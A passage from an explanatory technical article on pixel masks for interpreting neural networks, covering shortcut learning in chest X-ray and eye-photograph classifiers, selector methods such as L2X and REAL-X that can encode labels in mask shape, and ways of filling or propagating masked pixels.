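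Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches, mislabeled some images even though many patches supported the correct label. Considering the patches when ranking the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. The network had processed the object's pixels in the images it mislabeled this way, so a mask on its input would not have explained the mistakes.

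A pixel mask would be weak evidence about whether a network uses the backgrounds in ImageNet, because objects vary in size and position, and the same pixel can show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next. A mask that kept only the borders would suggest that the network relies on backgrounds, but the network could still rely on them if the mask kept the centre.

### X-rays with the lungs covered

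In chest X-rays, the patient's position varies less and doctors know where most signs of disease should appear. Researchers can therefore cover those areas and see whether a network still predicts the disease.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many studies reported very accurate diagnosis from X-rays. Most took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from elsewhere. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) resized X-rays from four collections so that the shorter side was 360 pixels. They blacked out a central square of up to 300 by 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet to identify which collection each X-ray came from.

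Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. With the lungs hidden, the AUC for telling two collections apart was at least 0.92 for every pair. A network could thus appear to diagnose COVID-19 just by recognising where the image came from. When AlexNet had to separate COVID-19 images from images in a collection missing from its training data, again with the lungs hidden, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68.

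Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, instead trained networks on the lungs alone. They used 2,678 images and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of detected cases that are real with the share of real cases detected. The best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.94 with whole images and 0.83 with lungs only.

They suspect that lettering printed on the images explains much of the difference. Patients too ill to stand need a portable machine, whose images often carry the words "AP Portable". Removing everything outside the lungs removes this clue, but networks given only the lungs could still tell the two main collections apart, with an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.93 for whole images. The networks may partly be detecting the disease itself, since most COVID-19 cases came from one collection and most normal images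 from the other.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used 93,203 X-rays from a single collection, PadChest, so differences between collections can't explain their results. They trained separate networks on five versions of the images: whole, without the lungs, without a box around the lungs, lungs only, and the box only. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every version gave an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when training and test images had the same mask. For pneumonia, the lowest AUC was 0.74, on images without the box. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60.

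Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. A radiology resident found 2 of 35 conditions in images with the lungs or the box removed, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are removed. The networks were therefore using signs that this doctor could not use.

Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on whole X-rays from another collection. The table gives the AUCs for three of the five conditions:

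| Training images | Effusion | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Without the lungs | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Without the box | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Lungs only | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Box only | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The networks trained without the lungs or the box may have scored low because they learned quirks of PadChest. But they were also seeing whole images for the first time, which could also have lowered their scores. The same problem affects the networks trained only on lungs, which did no better.

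Some of the area outside the lungs is medically relevant. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on 10,486 X-rays with tight masks, loose masks or none in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*. Tight masks consistently made the networks worse at detecting five abnormalities. Loose masks, which keep the area around the lungs, recovered part of the loss and made normal images easier to recognise. The results don't show how much accuracy was lost by removing real signs of disease and how much by removing shortcuts, because a mask removes both.

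### Newer models and missing evidence

Recent tests black out the sign of disease itself. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open-weight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays, including 452 on which a radiologist had marked the finding. In the four systems that clearly used the image, blacking out the marked region changed only 6% to 34% of correct answers, while blacking out an equal area in a comparable place changed 3% to 15%. The marked region therefore mattered more, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. All 452 X-rays showed the finding, so a system that tended to say "yes" could also stay correct under any mask. A language model given no image got 91.8% of these questions right.

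In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used an image-filling program to erase 219 lesions from several kinds of scan. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the original images. After the erasure, they still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of cases, compared with 9% to 31% for images that never had one. They reported nothing on blank images, so they were not answering from the question alone.

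Some erasures may have left part of a lesion behind. Specialists reviewed 36 of them and accepted 20 as complete. On those 20, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. Something else in the image, such as the surrounding tissue or traces the specialists missed, must have prompted many of those answers.

### The right region for the wrong reason

Sourget and colleagues' second dataset, Chákṣu, contains 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the hollow in its centre. The results with masks were reassuring here because the AUC was highest with only the disc, at 0.78, compared with 0.68 with the whole image and 0.58 without the disc.

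But the networks may have been using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, which shows that the network responds to the size of that area. A network trained on whole photographs might depend on size less, because the black around the visible area in a disc-only image makes its size unusually obvious.

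Shortcuts can occur even within the correct organ. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that X-ray models use one disease as a clue to another. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes networks that recognise a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it and perform worse on images without drains. By contrast, *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found disk-shaped markers throughout one source of COVID-19 X-rays.

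None of these researchers learned a first-layer mask, but one can work out roughly what it would show in a fully connected network trained on the same images:

| What the network uses | Likely pixel map |
|---|---|
| Lettering or a marker in the same place each time | A bright patch in the margin, where no disease could be |
| A drain whose position varies | No distinct patch |
| The contrast typical of one hospital's machine | No informative pattern, since almost any pixels would do |
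| The size of the optic disc | The disc and its edge, much as for a correct diagnosis |
| A different disease in the lungs | The lungs, as for a correct diagnosis |

The map is useful in the first case if the lettering stays in the same place. Teixeira and colleagues randomly flipped, shifted and rotated their training images, a common way to get more out of a small dataset. This would move the lettering and blur the patch.

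### Masking layers and unfamiliar backgrounds

If backgrounds mislead networks, a mask that hides them might help with new backgrounds. In the bachelor's thesis *Masking your problems away*, Nouwens (2026) tested this by placing MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, each digit appeared only on its own set of backgrounds. With one background per digit, a small convolutional network was almost perfect on those backgrounds but only 15% accurate on new ones. With 64 backgrounds per digit, the gap nearly disappeared.

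Nouwens then added a masking layer, which uses three small convolutions to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel of each image and multiplies the pixel by that number. The layer increased the parameter count by 0.9% and was trained with the rest of the network, with no separate training signal for finding the digit.

This layer did not help with black digits. Multiplying by a number below 1 can only darken a pixel, which makes the background look more like the digit. Versions that lightened the background improved accuracy on new backgrounds, but only once each digit had about eight or more backgrounds. With white digits, the results were reversed. With magenta digits, only one version gave a significant improvement.

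With four or fewer backgrounds per digit, the masks picked out random spots instead of the digit. This makes sense because the backgrounds alone then predict the label almost perfectly, so hiding them would not lower the training loss. The masking layer therefore didn't help in the cases where the network relied on the background most.

Changing the training data is a more direct way to deal with predictive backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the background no longer predicted the label. On such images, this network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on ordinary photographs, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

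Gurram and colleagues similarly trained a small model on scans with erased lesions. In the main test, it flagged only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present, far fewer than any of the commercial models. But it was no better than the model they started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair having one frame with a polyp and one without.

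## Moving objects, convolutions and masks for single images

In MNIST and chest X-rays, a given part of the image shows roughly the same thing each time. In most photographs, the position of objects varies from one image to the next, but a first-layer mask is the same for every image.

### A digit that can land anywhere

Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, shrank MNIST digits to 12 by 12 pixels and placed each one at random in a 28-by-28 frame, which allows 17 × 17 = 289 placements. Each image has at least 640 background pixels out of 784, but their positions vary, so hardly any pixel position is blank in every image. If every digit sat in the same place, at least 640 positions would be blank throughout the dataset, and a mask could block them without losing any information.

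How much a position matters now depends on how often a digit lands on it. Suppose that closing one gate makes the network misclassify 2% of the images in which the digit's box covers that pixel:

| Position in the frame | Placements that cover it | Images misclassified if its gate closes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 144 of 289 | 1.0% |
| Middle of an edge | 12 of 289 | 0.08% |
| Corner | 1 of 289 | 0.007% |

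If the penalty for an open gate is 0.00005 in units of the error rate, every gate is worth keeping open. At a penalty of 0.0005, the corner gates close while those in the centre and at the middle of each edge stay open. In both cases, the pixel map shows only where digits tend to appear, so letters or small chairs scattered in the same way would give much the same map.

Positions keep a fixed meaning across images that have been aligned. Researchers often align brain scans in a step called registration, in which software shifts, rotates and stretches each scan until it matches a standard brain. A given position then falls in about the same structure in every person. X-rays taken in a standard pose are also nearly aligned. In a table of patient records, the alignment is exact because each column always holds the same measurement.

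### Why masking a filter gives no pixel map

A convolutional network has a further problem, because its first-layer weights don't belong to positions at all. A 3-by-3 filter $K$ has nine weights and computes

$$h_{r,c} = \phi\Big(b + \sum_{u=0}^{2}\sum_{v=0}^{2} K_{uv}\,x_{r+u,\,c+v}\Big)$$

for every place $(r, c)$ where it fits in the image. On a 28-by-28 image, that gives 26 × 26 = 676 outputs from the same nine weights. A pixel away from the border enters nine of these outputs, once through each weight. Cutting $K_{00}$ removes one of those nine uses for all such pixels at once.

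Even if a mask leaves only one weight, the filter still reads 676 of the 784 pixels and misses only a thin strip at the border, whatever the images show. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, as many do, that one weight reads every second pixel in every second row. A pixel map would then show a regular grid that comes entirely from the network's design.

Torp and colleagues, working with photographs of faces, put a layer of pixel gates in front of the first convolution. Each gate multiplies the pixel at one position before any filter is applied, which restores a separate value for each position. But the gates don't align objects across images. On the scattered digits, the penalties and digit placements are the same for a convolutional network with such gates as in the table above, so its map would again show where digits land.

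### A selector that reads the image first

The alternative is to compute a new mask for each image. Naor and Lindenbaum do the equivalent for tables, using a small network that computes the stochastic gates for each row from that row's values. This can help even when each column holds the same measurement in every row, since a measurement may matter for one patient and not for another.

For images, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method called L2X. It trains two networks together, a selector that chooses $k$ pixels and a predictor that sees only those. One training step goes as follows:

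1. The selector reads the whole image and gives every pixel a score.
2. L2X uses these scores to draw $k$ sets of random weights with the same formula as concrete selectors, so each set puts nearly all its weight on one pixel.
3. Each pixel gets the largest of its $k$ weights. With four pixels and $k = 2$, draws of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.02, 0.95, 0.01) give (0.97, 0.02, 0.95, 0.01).
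4. L2X multiplies the image by these weights, which leaves at most $k$ pixels more or less intact and brings the others close to zero.
5. The predictor reads the result and outputs a probability for each label.
6. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to make the right label more probable. The "right" label can be the true one or the answer of a model that the user wants to explain.

After training, the mask for an image consists of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Computing it takes one run of the selector, whereas some older methods run the model thousands of times per image. A related method, *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), decides separately whether to keep each pixel and penalizes the number kept, so that number can vary between images.

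Chen and colleagues designed L2X to find the pixels with the most information about the label. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the selected pixels can be interpreted this way only if the predictor outputs the true probability of each label given those pixels' values. The six steps don't ensure that it does.

### A mask predictor for a finished network

Other researchers keep a trained network fixed and train only the part that makes the masks. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, studied networks that take one photograph and estimate the distance to every point in it. Let $N$ be such a network and $I$ a photograph. A second network, $G$, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and training minimises

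$$D\big(N(I),\; N(I \odot G(I))\big) + \lambda \times \text{average of } G(I)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two depth maps. For each batch, the method runs $N$ on the whole photographs, runs it again on the masked ones, compares the results and adjusts $G$. The comparison is with $N$'s own estimate, so the masks concern this network rather than the true distances.

Hu and colleagues also tried adjusting the mask for each photograph directly, without $G$, and got noisy patterns. Training $G$ to find the pixels whose removal does the most damage gave nothing useful.

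They tested the masks on 654 photographs of indoor scenes. The table gives the error against the true distances, first with the graded mask and then with every value above 0.025 changed to 1 and the rest to 0:

| $\lambda$ | Pixels above 0.025 | Error, graded mask | Error, on-off mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.605 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 0.699 | 0.668 |
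| 5 | 36.1% | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.772 | 0.882 |

Hu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 5$ and considered the loss acceptable. They conclude that a sparse set of pixels gives similar accuracy to the entire image, but this somewhat overstates the result because the error is a third higher.

The masks tend to keep edges, but not always the strongest ones. In one bedroom, the mask kept the faint lines where the floor meets the bed, and in another room it dropped a strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet. Small objects stayed whole. On road scenes, the masks kept a guard rail and dropped a bright white line on the road. Hu and colleagues also gave the network the output of an ordinary edge detector as a mask. Its depth estimates were less accurate than with $G$'s masks at the same sparseness, so $G$'s masks capture more than edges.

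In every road scene, the masks also highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where parallel lines seem to meet. The cameras were mounted on cars, so this point is probably in nearly the same place in every image. A single mask for the whole dataset might have highlighted it too.

### The answer in the shape of the mask

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST and let it select one pixel per image. The predictor got 96.0% of the digits right from that one pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784. No single brightness value can distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, which the predictor learned to decode.

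A simple code would be enough for the selector to pass the digit to the predictor. The code could assign each digit from 0 to 9 its own blank pixel. In this example, background pixels have the value −0.42 and hidden pixels are set to 0. When the selector classifies an image as a 7, it reveals only the pixel assigned to 7. The predictor then receives a single −0.42 among zeros and outputs "7" based on its position. The original values of the ten pixels carry no information about the digit because they are the same in every image.

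Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favours such codes. If the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as labels, the best solution under a penalty on open pixels selects at most one pixel per image. The penalty is meant to remove irrelevant pixels, but here it favours replacing the relevant ones with a code.

To detect this, they proposed a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on images with each pixel hidden at random with probability one half. The shape of a random mask contains no information about the digit, so this predictor can learn only from the pixels' values. The predictor then classifies images masked by the selector. Their selection method, REAL-X, trains its selector with this kind of predictor from the start.

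| Method, on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is about what a predictor would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. The figure may be slightly unfair to L2X, because the EVAL-X predictor was trained on random masks, which leave around 392 pixels visible and practically never just one. But even a predictor trained on single-pixel inputs could not recover much from them.

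L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X on X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, two classes of about equal size. Two radiologists ranked four methods' masks on 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X an average of 3.57.

Retraining on the kept pixels is the usual check for a dataset-level mask, but it fails here because a new network trained on L2X's one-pixel images would learn the code.

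### Hidden pixels that decide what the mask shows

Codes can be subtler than a blank pixel. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines a mask as encoding if the selector's choice of pixels gives information about the label that the pixels' values do not. A mask that is the same for every image cannot encode the label this way.

They give an example with three values, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ in 90% of cases, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ in 90% of cases. A selector shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should give the label 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Someone who also knows that the selector chose to show $a$ can infer that $c = 1$, even though the mask hides $c$, and raise this probability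 to 0.9.

Tests that examine what remains after removing the shown value don't detect the problem. When $a$ is removed and $c = 1$, the other two values contain no information about the label, so the mask appears to have captured everything.

EVAL-X does only partly better. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that a predictor assigns to the true label, and the table gives this score for a perfectly trained predictor. A coin toss scores −0.69 and certainty about the right answer scores 0. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice of mask adds about the label.

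| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | Information from the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $c$ | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | no | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| $c$, and $a$ or $b$ depending on it | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to a mask that shows everything relevant when the selector can show any number of values, but to the encoding mask when the selector can show only one.

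REAL-X has the same weakness, because its selector trains against the same kind of predictor. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two coloured ones on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determined which photograph gave the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, in every image it selected the photograph that gave the label, so a user would conclude that the colour was irrelevant.

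STRIPE-X detected this, but it depends on trained models that estimate how likely each mask is, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates can lead to mistakes. Their experiments used five variables, four patches or short film reviews. A mask over 784 separate pixels can take far more shapes, which would make the estimates much harder.

A mask can also leak the label when the user asks for evidence for one particular class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) found in *Don't be fooled* that popular class-specific methods can make the chosen class look more likely than it is. They recommend masks that keep each class's probability close to its value for the whole image.

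### What replaces a removed pixel

A fixed network, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, can't learn a code together with the selector. But setting a pixel to zero only changes its colour, and the network processes the new colour like any other.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. The convolutional network ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones. They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

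This undermines any method that measures the importance of pixels by removing them. LIME, for example, hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The patches it ranked highest with one colour agreed with those it ranked highest with another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

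Vision transformers can avoid this problem because each patch enters as a separate token labelled with its position, so a researcher can leave out tokens instead of painting over patches. With tokens missing, a transformer of similar size, ViT-S, still classified the flatworm as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug. Across the test images, its prediction stayed the same even when large parts were missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking but transformers classify correctly after tokens are discarded, though these are selected illustrations.

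Part of the advantage probably comes from the transformers themselves. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) cites work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out and no tokens dropped. Jain and colleagues also found that training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing makes it much less sensitive to black patches, but this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to study.

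### Carrying the mask through the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a remedy for convolutional networks that needs no retraining. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask along with the image and does the following at each convolution:

1. It sets the hidden area to zero, then fills a strip along its boundary with the average of the neighbouring visible values. The strip is as wide as the filter.
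2. It applies the network's filters as usual.
3. It marks an output as visible if the filter touched at least one visible input there, and hides the others.

Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, the method averages over only the visible places. The strip filled from neighbouring values prevents false edges. In the row 4, 6, ?, ?, where the question marks are hidden values, filling with black gives 4, 6, 0, 0, and a filter that detects differences between neighbours responds to the drop from 6 to 0. Filling from the neighbours gives 4, 6, 6, 6, which has no drop.

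To compare methods, they hid more and more patches until nothing was left and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process:

| Patches hidden first | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Random order | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Least important | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Hiding random parts of an image with black or grey patches did more harm than hiding the most important parts first. If lost content caused the errors, the reverse should be true. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, while the important patches tend to form one connected area. With layer masking, the three rows are in the expected order, and accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half the image hidden at random.

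They also report that LIME's maps match object outlines better with layer masking. This is weaker evidence, because if a network relies on the background, an accurate map should not match the object.

A network can identify a removed object from the shape of the hole it leaves. Cutting a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses, and filling it with black also gives it the right colour. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared such holes with the same holes cut into quarters and moved to opposite corners. Of the three methods, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with object-shaped holes and the highest with rearranged ones, so it depended least on the shape. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey gaps handled grey well in general but still seemed to recognise sunglasses from their outline.

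### Filling the gap with other images

Another approach is to fill hidden pixels with realistic content. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are versions of one statistical model, and identify a weakness all three share, which is that they fill hidden pixels with constant values. They instead draw several plausible completions of the hidden area, given the visible pixels, and average the predictions. This also makes codes harder for the predictor to read. If the selector shows only blank pixel 7, the completions will have background at the other nine code pixels too, so the predictor can't tell which one the selector chose. Senetaire and colleagues report more plausible selections with this method.

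However, the completions can bring back what the researcher wanted to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if a mask hides a dog's snout, a good image generator may well draw another snout. Gurram and colleagues may also have only partly erased some of the lesions in their 2026 work.

Grimm and colleagues filled in the hidden pixels more simply, with pixels from a random training image. Their masks for the scattered digits kept a patch around each digit and a grid of background pixels that was the same in every image. They suggest that the classifier first uses the grid to locate the digit and then examines that area. When they retrained everything on images with no digits in the bottom right corner, the grid disappeared from that corner, and the classifier did worse on digits placed there.

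The filling might explain the grid instead. A random training image contains its own digit, which could confuse the classifier. Keeping the real background at regular intervals would break up this second digit. No second digit ever appears in the bottom right corner, so there is nothing to break up there. The lower accuracy in that corner is expected under either explanation, since the classifier had never seen a digit there. Filling with plain background would help decide between the two.

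### What each kind of mask can claim

| | Dataset-level mask | Per-image mask |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that move | Shows where they tend to land | Can follow them |
| A hidden pixel can still affect the answer | No | Yes, by changing the mask |
| The mask's shape can contain the label | No | Yes |
| Retraining on the kept pixels tests whether they are sufficient | Yes | Not by itself, because a new network can learn the code |
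| The network is used to the gaps | Yes, if it trained with the mask | Only if it trained with many different masks |

The most important difference, in the second row, is that a dataset-level mask keeps a hidden pixel's value out of the network, whereas a selector uses the whole image to choose which pixels to hide. In Puli and colleagues' example, the selector always hides $c$, but $c$ determines which of the other two values the predictor receives, so changing $c$ can change the prediction.

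When a separate network such as $G$ produces the masks, they support an even narrower claim. Hu and colleagues showed that the depth network gives a roughly similar estimate from the kept pixels when the others are set to zero. The kept pixels are therefore approximately sufficient for that photograph with zero as the fill value, but this doesn't show whether the network relied on the same pixels when it saw the whole photograph.
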